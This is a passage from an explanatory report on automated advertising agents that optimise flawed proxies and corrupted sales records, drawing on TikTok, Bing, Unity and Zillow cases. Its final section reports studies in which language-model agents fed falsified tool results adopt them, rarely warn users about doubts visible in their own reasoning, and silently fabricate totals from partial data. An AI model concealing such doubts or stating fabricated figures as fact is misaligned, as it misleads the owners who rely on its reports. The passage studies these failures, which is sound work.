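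A bidding agent, by contrast, scales its bid to credited sales in every auction. If credited sales are a third too high, its bids will be a third too high as well, even for good campaigns that any sensible threshold would have approved.

Uneven overstatement is worse for the agent, because the agent moves money towards whatever has the cheapest credited sales. In the earlier example, it would rather pay $3.90 for a click on the shop's own name than $1.20 for one on "waterproof boots", because the first works out at $39 per credited sale and the second at $40. A misjudged campaign wastes its own budget under a threshold, but with a maximising agent it can also draw money away from better campaigns.

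The 12–20% figure also comes from campaigns as advertisers happened to run them. An agent that searches thousands of audiences and search terms for the highest last-click count will favour those whose counts are overstated, so its error rate could be much higher.

### Adjusting for who saw the advertisement

To account for advertisements reaching people who were already likely to buy, an analyst might compare people who saw a campaign with similar people who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tested this approach in *Close Enough?* (2023), using 663 large Facebook experiments. They set aside the control groups and tried to reproduce the experimental results from the remaining data, using two statistical methods and more than 5,000 features of the users and experiments. These features included people's interests, their earlier purchases and the platform's predictions of how they would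 respond.

Neither method worked well. The results are in terms of *lift*, the percentage by which a campaign raises conversions.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 6% | 62 percentage points |

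With an error of that size, a campaign that raised purchases by 6% could appear to have raised them by 68%.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer's 2022 working version of *Close Enough?* attributes inaccurate estimates of advertising's effects more to the data than to the methods. A person sees an ad only if it enters and wins an auction, and the result depends on details of that moment that platforms typically do not keep. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, so storing those details would be very expensive. An advertiser has far less data than Facebook, so it is unlikely to do better by adjusting its own last-click reports.

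### Correcting the count at TikTok

TikTok advertises to attract new users, and its attribution system credits many of them to the wrong cause. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, describe how the company uses occasional experiments to correct the daily count. They define the share of attributed conversions that advertising did not cause as

non-incremental share = 1 − (extra conversions ÷ attributed conversions).

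The non-incremental share is the fraction of credited users that a channel did not bring in. If attribution credits a channel with 3,000 new users and an experiment finds that it brought in 1,000, the share is 1 − 1,000/3,000, or 67%. In the eight results that Li and colleagues publish in detail, raw attribution overstated the number of extra users by 179% to 334%, which corresponds to non-incremental shares of 64% to 77%.

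The overstatement also differed between channels. In one round of experiments in one market, it was 214% for one channel and 334% for another. If each channel had brought in 1,000 extra users for the same money, attribution would have credited the first with 3,140 and the second with 4,340. An agent would have moved money to the second channel for no benefit.

Experiments are too slow and expensive to run on every channel every day, so TikTok uses a statistical model to fill the gaps. Trained on past experiments, the model predicts a channel's extra users from the calendar, the channel's recent activity and indicators of how fast the platform is growing without advertising. The researchers chose growth indicators that do not automatically move when a team changes its budget, because otherwise the company's spending decisions could distort its estimate of how many users would have come anyway.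 The corrected count is the attributed count multiplied by one minus the predicted share of users who would have come anyway.

The model was tested on experiments run after those used to fit it. Over 18 rounds in up to eight markets, it cut the average error by 91% compared with raw attribution. In the eight detailed results, its estimates were within 10% of the experimental ones.

Budget decisions are often made for single campaigns, so the system divides each channel's non-incremental users among its campaigns. Li and colleagues point out that this division does not measure each campaign's effect. An agent that uses these figures to optimise individual campaigns is again relying on an untested proxy, even though the channel total is sound.

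After TikTok began using the corrected figures, its teams changed their budgets, and the measured non-incremental share fell by about 15 percentage points. This was not a controlled comparison, and markets and products may have changed over the same period. The share can also fall when a company buys less advertising. A comparison of similar markets with and without the correction would have been more informative, especially if it had measured total new users per dollar.

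The formula gives a negative share when an experiment finds more extra conversions than attribution recorded. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (Konitzer, 2026) models one such case, in which people see an advertisement on a social network but buy the product on a marketplace that does not report the sale back. Last-click counts can therefore be too low, and an advertiser that cuts every channel by a standard percentage could underfund some good ones.

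### Worse search results and higher revenue at Bing

Experiments protect against a bad proxy only if they measure the right outcome. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. These users each made over 10% more distinct queries and brought in over 30% more revenue. Two of the executives' main long-term goals were Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so by figures like these the bug would have looked like an improvement.

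The figures were accurate, but people searched again because the first results had not helped them, and clicked more advertisements because the advertisements now looked relatively useful. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which can increase revenue until the customers go elsewhere. An agent set to maximise either figure could have learned to make the results worse, and short randomised experiments would have made the change look successful.

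To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, because satisfied people should come back more often. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is not a useful measure in an experiment, because the experimenter decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session are hard to interpret, since they may rise because people are struggling or fall because people have given up. Bing still valued increases in revenue, but only if they did not reduce measures such as sessions per user.

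For example, a user who has ten sessions a month with two queries each makes 20 queries. If worse results cut this to nine sessions but raise the average to 2.5 queries per session, total queries rise by 12.5% to 22.5, while sessions per user fall by 10%.

Sessions per user is still a proxy. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better experience eventually attracts more users, an assumption their experiments could not test. They also warn that the same mistake can occur in advertising. A search engine that buys advertisements to attract visitors might set its bids by the number of queries each visitor makes, and so pay most for people who land on mediocre pages and have to keep searching.

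### Health spending in place of health need

The health-care algorithm described earlier used the cost of treatment as a proxy for health needs. This measure was equally plausible, but the result was more serious. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) estimated that removing the racial disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

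The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. They made more emergency visits and fewer ordinary outpatient visits.

The hospital automatically selected patients for its extra-care programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

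According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change what the algorithm predicted. The new target combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic illnesses, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

The hospital wants to enrol the patients the programme will help most, so even an accurate measure of illness would not be quite the right target. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments. An advertiser makes a similar assumption when it treats the people most likely to buy as the people an advertisement is most likely to persuade.

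### Testing a proxy before automating on it

A proxy is useful to an agent if actions that raise it also raise the true objective. A business can test this by changing its actions at random and measuring the effect on both. A correlation between the two isn't enough, since last-click sales and total sales are both high among loyal customers whom advertising barely affects.

The shop could copy eBay and turn off one type of advertisement in a random half of its cities. If total sales fall by one for every ten credited sales that disappear, then 10% of the credited sales were incremental. The shop can then adjust its target and keep the same bidding software. For searches on the shop's own name, a limit of $40 per extra sale becomes $4 per credited sale. At 0.10 credited sales per click, the agent bids $4 × 0.10 = $0.40 per click. For "waterproof boots", where five in six credited sales are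 incremental, the limit is $33.33 per credited sale and the bid is $1.00 per click. These bids appear in the last column of the first table.

A single ratio for the whole account would be less useful. Across all the Meta campaigns, about 69% of credited conversions were incremental, but the figure was 76% for online retailers and 48% for travel companies. The shop should at least test ads on searches for its own name separately from the rest. Lewis and Rao found that sales are noisy, so a small shop may learn only whether the incremental share is nearer 10% or 80%, but that is enough to correct the worst bids.

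The test should also match the decision the agent will make. Turning a campaign off measures its average effect, while the agent usually decides whether to spend a little more or less. Suppose $1,000 of advertising brings in 30 extra sales and $1,500 brings in 35. At the higher budget, each extra sale costs about $43 on average, but the last $500 brings in only five of them, at $100 each. An experiment comparing the two budgets would show this.

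A more detailed correction requires many experiments. When Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 50 experimental results, its R² was 0.37, rising to 0.72 with 400 results and 0.81 with 1,600. Few advertisers could run so many large tests, so most would have to rely on a platform's model, which may be less accurate for them. The model's R² fell from 0.87 for advertisers already in the training data to 0.72 for new ones. For small advertisers, it fell from 0.86 to 0.30 when the training data contained only larger ones, although that test included just 55 results from small advertisers.

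The relationship also changes over time. A model trained only on results from 2019 had an R² of 0.60 in early 2020, compared with 0.81 for one trained on results from 2020. An owner should therefore check any correction against later experiments, as TikTok does. The owner should repeat the check once the agent is running, because the agent will change which customers and advertisements produce the credited sales.

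Lewis and Wong propose that the agent run its own experiment by randomising some of its bids. To limit the cost, it would randomise mainly where it is uncertain about an advertisement's effect, and would use ordinary predictions where these agree with the experimental ones. The experiment would still cost the owner some money, because some random bids will be too high and others will lose auctions worth winning.

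## How bad records become wrong actions and then bad training data

Even if the shop has tested its proxy and adjusted its target for sales that would have happened anyway, its agent will bid the wrong amount if the sales records are wrong. A *corrupted input* is a record that does not match the facts, such as a sale that appears twice in the database. It can do harm when the agent acts on it straight away, and again later if the agent learns from it.

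### Eight kinds of corrupted input

The table sorts faults by how they arise. Several examples come from Search Engine Journal's *The Conversion Setup Errors That Break Smart Bidding*, in which a marketing consultant describes faults that can mislead Google's automated bidding.

| Fault | Business example |
|---|---|
| Missing | A website update empties the field for the value of an order, so the platform receives a sale with no value. |
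| Duplicated | A customer reloads the confirmation page, and the tag sends the same order again. |
| Delayed | Staff upload telephone orders once a month, so recent advertisements appear to sell less than they do. |
| Out of date | A €200 order stays in the records at €200 after the customer returns €60 of goods. |
| Wrong unit | A shop that sells in several countries records an order for 6,000 yen as $6,000. |
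| Wrong match | An import treats the identifier of an abandoned basket as an order number and counts a sale that never happened. |
| Plausible but false | A shop enters the cost of every product as 80% of its price, although real costs vary. |
| Faked | A bot fills in a form asking for a quote. |

Some of these faults are much easier to spot than others. At 150 yen to the dollar, the Japanese order is worth $40, so its record is 150 times too high and stands out in any list of sales. The 80% cost figure looks ordinary, and according to Search Engine Journal, Google's guidance suggests it as an estimate. But if two products each sell for $100 and cost $60 and $95, the records show a profit of $20 on each instead of $40 and $5, so an agent that bids on profit will value them equally.

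A delayed record has the same effect as a missing one until it arrives. Suppose 2% of the shop's clicks eventually lead to a sale, but only 40% of those sales are in the records after a week. An agent that estimates the sales rate after a week, without allowing for the delay, gets 0.8% and bids $0.32 instead of $0.80. It will also favour products that people buy on impulse over those they think about for a month.

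Matching faults can also leave sales out of the agent's data. One of Google's tools matches sales to signed-in users through a *hash*, a code computed from the customer's email address. Any change to the address gives a different code, so a capital letter or a stray space is enough to prevent a match. A company with a sales team can lose its most valuable records when a customer fills in a form with a personal address and later signs the contract with a work address, because the platform can't connect the contract to the click. The agent then learns which advertisements lead to completed forms, but not which lead to contracts.

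The damage depends on which parts of a record the agent uses. Target-cost bidding counts sales and ignores their value, so recording a sale in the wrong currency does no harm. The same error would badly mislead an agent that aims for a set revenue per advertising dollar. A duplicated order misleads both agents because it inflates both the sales count and the revenue.

Many of these faults produce no error message. Search Engine Journal describes a website change that stops customers' details from reaching the platform while the number of recorded sales stays normal. By the time anyone notices, the bidding model may have trained for a month on the poorer data. The article has no figures on how common such faults are.

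Faults also tend to affect some customers more than others. If the checkout sends some customers to a payment company's website, the tag may lose the details needed to match their sales. A test purchase that stays on the shop's own site would not reveal the fault, and the agent would bid less for the kinds of customer who use the payment company, even if they buy just as often.

### When the shop's tag counts wrongly

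The shop's agent multiplies its $40 target by the recorded number of sales per click. The true rate is 2%, which gives a bid of $0.80. If the tag sends every sale twice, the recorded rate is 4% and the bid rises to $1.60. If half the sales go unrecorded, the recorded rate is 1% and the bid falls to $0.40.

The table shows a week of advertising once the bids have adjusted. It assumes that the shop pays its full bid, that each sale brings in $60 before advertising costs, and that higher bids win more auctions.

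| | Accurate records | Every sale counted twice | Half the sales missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $0.80 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Clicks | 1,000 | 1,500 | 400 |
| Advertising cost | $800 | $2,400 | $160 |
| Recorded sales | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| Recorded cost per sale | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Actual sales | 20 | 30 | 8 |
| Actual cost per sale | $40 | $80 | $20 |
| Recorded profit | $400 | $1,200 | $80 |
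| Actual profit | $400 | −$600 | $320 |

With double counting, the report shows three times as many sales at exactly the target cost, while the shop loses $20 on every sale. The report looks healthy because the same inflated count sets the bid and measures the result. Let *k* be the number of recorded sales for each actual sale. Then

bid = $40 × *k* × true rate,

recorded cost per sale = bid ÷ (*k* × true rate) = $40,

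actual cost per sale = bid ÷ true rate = $40 × *k*.

The *k* cancels out of the recorded cost, so an owner who checks only whether the agent meets its target can't detect the fault. The actual cost can also reach $80 in a second-price auction, because the agent can raise its bids until the recorded average is $40.

The fault is even harder to notice when the budget is fixed. With $800 a week and a bid of $1.60, the shop buys 500 clicks and makes 10 sales, which the tag records as 20. Spending, recorded sales and recorded cost per sale are the same as before the fault. Only the number of clicks, the price per click and the conversion rate would change in the report.

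An early drop in the cost per recorded sale may be a brief sign of trouble. Until the bids adjust, 1,000 clicks at $0.80 produce 40 recorded sales, at a cost of $20 each instead of $40. But a manager who sees the cost halve and then return to $40, with more recorded sales, may well conclude that the campaign is doing better.

In this example, missing sales reduce the shop's profit by $80, compared with $1,000 for double counting, because the agent gives up some good clicks but doesn't overpay for the rest. The shop is also more likely to investigate, since its recorded sales have dropped from 20 to 4. But if a bid of $0.40 won no auctions, the shop would lose the whole $400.

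### Why cheap fake leads attract money

Many businesses advertise to get *leads*, people who ask for a quote or a call, and make the sale later. MarTech's *Bad data is teaching AI to waste your ad budget* gives an illustration in which an agent counts every completed form equally. The agent attracts more mildly curious people because they are cheaper to reach than serious buyers. The cost per lead falls from $40 to $25, but the number of good leads halves.

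Those forms come from real people, so this is a proxy fault. When bots fill in the forms, the records are false, which is a measurement fault. Bots can do more damage because they can produce almost any number of leads at very little cost.

Suppose an insurance broker advertises on two websites. On a news site, clicks cost $0.80 and 2% of them produce a genuine lead. On a games site, clicks cost $0.50 and 0.5% produce a genuine lead, but bots fill in the form after another 9.5%. If the agent moves $1,000 from the news site to the games site, recorded leads rise from 25 to 200, while genuine leads fall from 25 to 10. The reported cost per lead drops from $40 to $5. A games site owner who earns money from each click also has a reason to run the bots.

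Fake leads can raise the broker's spending elsewhere too. An agent with a target average of $40 can pay more than that for some leads if others cost less. After buying 200 leads on the games site for $1,000, it could buy 100 genuine leads at $110 each. It would then have spent $12,000 on 300 recorded leads, an average of $40. Removing the games site from the campaign would stop both kinds of waste, but in the report it looks like the broker's best site.

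The broker could instead count a lead only after a salesperson has spoken to the customer. This would exclude most bots and many casual enquiries, but the agent would have fewer records to learn from. In one of MarTech's examples, an account spends $20,000 a month and gets 500 leads, of which 150 qualify and about 50 are valuable. By chance alone, a count of 500 varies by about 4% and a count of 50 by about 14%. The owner would also have to raise the target, since each qualified lead costs about $133. If the target stayed at $40, the agent would bid less than a third as much as before.

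### Learning from corrupted records

A fault that hides sales also leaves the agent with less data to learn from. With half its sales missing, the shop's agent records 4 sales a week instead of 20, so it needs seven and a half weeks, instead of one and a half, to collect the 30 conversions Google recommends for judging a campaign. According to MarTech, if records stop arriving altogether, the platform makes serious bidding changes by the third day, and most campaigns shrink to almost nothing within a week. This timetable is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and a system that learns more slowly would take longer.

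An underestimate of a search term's sales can outlast the fault that caused it. If the agent stops bidding on the term, it gets no new sales data to correct the estimate, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An overestimate is easier to correct once the records are accurate, because the agent keeps buying clicks and sees that they lead to fewer sales than it predicted.

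Retraining can also carry a fault forward after it has been repaired. Suppose the platform trains a new model at the start of each month on the previous three months of clicks, and the shop's tag counts every sale twice throughout March. The March model was trained on accurate winter records, so the bid stays at $0.80, and the report shows a cost of $20 per sale. Engineers repair the tag on the last day of the month, but the April model is trained on two months at 2% and one at 4%. If the number of clicks is the same each month, the model estimates 2.67% and bids $1.07, which raises the actual cost per sale to about $53.

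The March records stay in the training data until the end of June, so a one-month fault causes three months of overbidding unless someone removes the bad records. Because the report shows excellent results while the tag is broken and poor ones after the repair, a manager could easily blame the decline on the engineers who fixed the tag.

Testing the new model may not expose the error. Engineers usually test a model on records that they kept out of its training data. If those records come from March, they show 400 sales from 10,000 clicks when customers made only 200 purchases. Engineers would therefore reject a model that correctly predicts a 2% sales rate in favor of one that predicts 4%. Testing on records from February would reveal the discrepancy, although an engineer might attribute it to a change in the market.

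### When an error settles, stays or grows

A simple equation describes how an error changes from one round of learning to the next:

next error = gain × present error + new fault.

The *gain* measures how much of the present error returns in the next round. If it lies between 0 and 1 and the new fault is the same each time, the error settles at

new fault ÷ (1 − gain).

With a new fault of 10, for example, the error approaches 20 at a gain of 0.5 and 100 at a gain of 0.9.

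The earlier stockroom sensor, which misses one item in ten, shows how serious a gain below 1 can be. Suppose a grocer's customers want 100 cartons of fresh milk a day, and an agent orders as many cartons as the sensor recorded the day before. The grocer starts with 100 cartons and sells them all, but the sensor records 90. The next day the grocer has only 90 to sell, the sensor records 81, and the agent orders 81. The shortfall follows the equation exactly:

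next shortfall = 0.9 × present shortfall + 10.

After ten rounds the agent orders about 35 cartons. The shortfall approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, so the agent eventually orders no milk.

Repairing the sensor stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. The grocer sells all 35 cartons, the sensor correctly records 35, and the agent orders 35 again. The new fault is zero, but the gain has risen to 1, so the shortfall persists. The records are accurate, but they include only what the grocer sold, which is less than customers wanted. If the agent ordered 20% more than it recorded selling, orders would pass 100 again within six rounds. The same rule would have prevented the decline even with the faulty sensor. Orders would have settled at 108 cartons, and the grocer would have wasted eight a day.

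When the gain is 1 and a new fault occurs in every round, the error grows by the same amount each time. When the gain is above 1, the error multiplies each round and keeps growing even after someone repairs the original fault. At a gain of 1.2, an error of 1 percentage point becomes about 6 points after ten rounds and 38 after twenty.

A gain above 1 requires actions that make a mistaken prediction come true. Pagan and colleagues noted that charging a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. Suppose a lender raises interest enough to cause another 1.2 percentage points of defaults for each point by which it overestimates a group's default rate. The next model learns from those defaults and estimates an even higher risk. The estimate must eventually stop rising, perhaps because the lender reaches a legal limit on interest or has no borrowers left in the group.

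The shop's bidding agent is safer in this respect, because paying more for a click doesn't make the customer more likely to buy. Its errors persist mainly through old records in the training data. In most businesses the gain changes over time and is hard to measure, so the equation is more useful for thinking about what a repair will achieve than for forecasting.

### Unity's advertising problems in 2022

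Unity makes software for building video games and also runs an advertising network. Its Audience Pinpointer tool used machine learning to estimate each player's value to advertisers. In May 2022 the company told investors that problems with the tool would reduce that year's revenue by about $110 million.

Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022) identify two causes. One was "a fault in our platform" that made Audience Pinpointer less accurate. The other was that some of its models' training data had lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer. Chief executive John Riccitiello said the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency".

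An analyst asked that day how one customer's data could do so much damage. Ingrid Lestiyo, who ran the advertising business, replied that the data had caused only part of the loss. In the call transcript, Unity (2022) attributes the training-data problem to several incidents and gives the customer's data as one example. When the analyst also asked whether the platform fault was a software bug or a data problem, Lestiyo said only that a combination of things had reduced the tool's accuracy. She ruled out Apple's iOS 14 privacy changes as the cause, though the tool's rapid growth after those changes had made the fault more expensive.

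The $110 million loss covers the platform fault, the customer's bad data, the time needed to recover, and delays to new products while engineers worked on repairs. Unity expected about $66 million of the loss in the second quarter, $33 million in the third and $11 million in the fourth. It didn't divide the total between the platform fault and the bad data. It also didn't explain what was wrong with the customer's records, which could have been duplicated, faked or in the wrong unit.

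Repairing the data was only the first step in Unity's recovery. Lestiyo told analysts in May that the company had to rebuild the data and then retrain its models, and that revenue would return only after customers saw better results and spent more. By August, according to Unity's *Q2 FY2022 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2022), the company had removed the bad data from its models and added monitoring. The tool's accuracy was improving. Eight teams were working seven-day weeks on the repairs and on new products (Unity, 2022). But second-quarter revenue from the division that included advertising was $159 million, 13% less than a year earlier.

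Unity had also cut its full-year forecast again in July. On the August call it blamed the wider economy and said it was hard to predict when advertising revenue would recover. These explanations are plausible, but they come from managers who had good reason to present the problem as temporary. Investors sued, alleging that Unity had failed to disclose deficiencies in its platform. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a court dismissed the case in March 2025 and barred the investors from refiling it. The case never went to trial, which might have established what went wrong.

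Unity later replaced Audience Pinpointer with a new system, Vector. AdExchanger's *Unity's AI Ad Platform Is Out Of Beta After A Complete Rebuild* connects the rebuild to the bad customer data of 2022, but leaves out the separate platform fault. Competition also appears to have been a motive. In its third-quarter 2024 report, Unity (2024) said that competition had reduced its advertising revenue and that it was improving its machine learning and data systems to compete.

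If traffic for an advertiser suddenly surges, Vector isolates the new data and checks whether the pattern repeats or appears elsewhere before the model learns from it. This safeguard should stop a brief burst of bad records, but it might not stop a tag that counts every sale twice, because that pattern would repeat every day.

When Unity finished moving to its new system, Vector, in 2025, it claimed a 15–20% increase in installations and in the value of in-game purchases (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unity completes Vector migration, claims immediate "15-20% lift" in results*, 2025). By the third quarter of 2026, Vector had grown 126% in a year and helped Unity to its first profitable quarter since going public (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unity posts first profit since its IPO as Vector grows 126%*, 2026). These figures don't show how much the protection against bad data contributed, because Unity rebuilt the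 whole system at once.

### Zillow Offers and the price of houses

Zillow, an American property website, lost more money than Unity, but its case is much weaker evidence about corrupted records. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes. In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

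Zillow had been growing very quickly. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The reduction averaged about $31,000 per home bought that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought.

Zillow's own explanation, given by its chief executive, Rich Barton, was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". A business that renovates and resells homes has to predict what each one will sell for months after buying it. That forecast can be badly wrong even if every record of past sales is correct.

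Limited capacity probably made the forecasting problem worse, because the longer a company holds a home, the further ahead it has to forecast the price. When Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, it cited a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Zillow also said a lack of resale capacity had pushed some sales into the next quarter.

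Zillow didn't mention faulty data in its announcement. Some of its records may have been wrong, as in any large database, but nothing in the company's account suggests that they caused the loss.

*Adverse selection* is a more plausible contributor. It occurs when the people who accept an offer are those for whom it is too generous. Suppose a company values homes worth $400,000, and its estimates are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by $20,000 on every purchase, even though its estimates are right on average. In practice, the effect would be smaller because some owners would accept a low offer to avoid the trouble of an ordinary sale. A bidding agent faces a similar problem, called the winner's curse.

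Zillow's announcement doesn't mention adverse selection either, and its totals can't be used to distinguish it from poor forecasting. To tell the two apart, Zillow could compare the homes it bought with similar homes whose owners turned its offers down. If both groups later sold below Zillow's predictions by about the same amount, the cause was poor forecasting. A shortfall only among the homes it bought would point to adverse selection.

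## How language-model agents respond to wrong tool results

The shop's bidding formula multiplies its target by whatever sales rate it receives, so it doubles its bids when a faulty tag counts every sale twice. A language model running the same campaign could compare the new rate with last week's and look for an explanation before changing any bids, but experiments are needed to show how often language models do this.

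A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a database query. A program runs the request and adds the result, or *tool return*, to the model's context, which is all the text the model can read at that point. The model then uses the context to write its next request or take an action, such as changing a bid. A false return stays in the context, so it can affect every later step.

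To study how agents respond to wrong tool results, researchers falsify the results. When they report that a model "noticed" an error, they mean that it treated the result as a problem in its text or next actions.

### Three tools that return false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search, a sub-agent and a code executor.

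The models answered 418 factual questions using web search. Another model rewrote the relevant search results so that they all gave the same false answer. Each false answer was plausible because it had once been true or was easy to confuse with the truth. For example, the results listed Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.

A *sub-agent* is a second language model that does part of a task and reports back. In this study, the sub-agent supplied summaries of papers and novels without the original text, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The models used the code executor to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

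The *adoption rate* is the percentage of cases in which the false content reached the agent and then appeared in its final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the model usually answers correctly without the tool. If a model usually answers 50 questions correctly without the tool but gives the false answer to 28 of them after searching, its override rate is 56%.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
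|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a false result can be reasonable. Every relevant search result gave the same wrong answer, and a model whose training data names last year's chancellor should normally defer to a current source. Deferring is harder to justify for facts that never change, but the override rate for those was still 54%. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving the false results.

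With business data, the models would probably adopt false numbers more often than the average for the code executor suggests. They adopted a false number 56% of the time when it had the right sign, as a wrong sales figure usually does, but only 15% of the time when it had the wrong sign. They also adopted false results much less often for addition (13%) than for logarithms (57%), which are harder to check without a tool.

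Agents adopted cruder errors less often. The adoption rate was 12.6% when the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, and 24.5% when the code executor's numbers were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101.

Six of the models also received the false arithmetic results from the user instead of a tool. They adopted the false results 2% of the time, compared with 40% when the results came from the tool, so they could do much of the arithmetic themselves. But the prompt for the tool version told them to use the code executor, so instruction-following may explain some of the difference.

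Yang and colleagues ran a smaller search test on four leading models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models' adoption rates were 49–59% and their override rates were 33–40%. The override rates are imprecise because the test had only 90 questions. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

Errors also combine when a task needs more than one tool. In 54 problems, six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and use that value in a calculation. When both tools gave correct results, average accuracy was 98–99%. When both gave false results, it was 26% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 20% if it came from a search. This is close to what independent errors would produce. With the sub-agent, the models adopted 49% of the false facts and 55% of the false calculations, so about 0.51 × 0.45 = 23% of answers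 should avoid both errors.

### Doubts that the user never sees

Yang and colleagues studied two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They searched this reasoning for signs of doubt in runs where the model gave the code executor's false number as its answer. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and it contained the correct number in 73% and 64% of them. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so in 7% of the runs.

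The count of conflicts includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so some were not doubts about the number. Cases where the model stated the correct number are stronger evidence, because it had the right answer in its context and still gave the wrong one.

Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false search or code results included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote two thirds of those warnings, and the other 13 models included one in only 1.5% of such answers. An owner who reads only an agent's answers would therefore miss most of its doubts. Reading the reasoning would help with some models, but the GPT and Gemini models in this test provided only summaries of their reasoning, and often provided no summary.

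### When a tool is worse than no tool

A wrong tool result does more harm if the agent would have done well without the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured this by running the same agent with correct, missing and misleading evidence, keeping the prompt and available actions the same. The table shows scores out of 100. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages, the score measures how closely the words of the answer match the correct one. For the other two tasks, it is the percentage of correct answers.

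| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a tool has to be to be worth using. If each run gets either all correct or all misleading evidence, the tool helps only when the share of runs with correct evidence exceeds

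(no evidence − misleading) ÷ (correct − misleading).

On HotpotQA, the required tool reliability is 17.6 ÷ 40.1 = 44% for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.9 ÷ 63.0 = 79% for GPT-4o. The stronger model needs a more reliable tool because it can answer more questions from memory, so wrong tool results can spoil more answers it would otherwise get right.

The misleading evidence in the table was severe, because every search on HotpotQA returned text from the wrong page. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, so running out of steps may explain part of its low score. But Qwen2.5-7B also scored only 9.5 when the wrong pages were closely related to the question. A single misleading search did much less harm than repeated ones, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and later ones were correct.

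Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tried an automatic check that fetched each result twice and discarded it if the two copies disagreed. The check let through no corrupted results, but it changed the Qwen model's score by only 0.5 to 5.9 points, depending on how many results were corrupt. It also discarded sound results. When 70% of results are corrupt, two independent copies are both sound only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and the check accepted 8%. It lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.7 to 4.8 points. That model scored only 2.9 without evidence, so it had little knowledge of its own to use when the check rejected a result.

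All of these models are old or small by late-2026 standards, so their exact scores matter less than the comparison with the no-evidence condition, which few other tests include.

### Partial data and plain refusals

A broken tool can also return an error message or only some of the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a web server, with a tool made to fail in one of nine ways. Over 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of runs they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. In the other 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the researchers call silent fabrication.

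In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The fabrication rate was 38% when tools returned partial data like this and 15% when the operating system refused access to a file.

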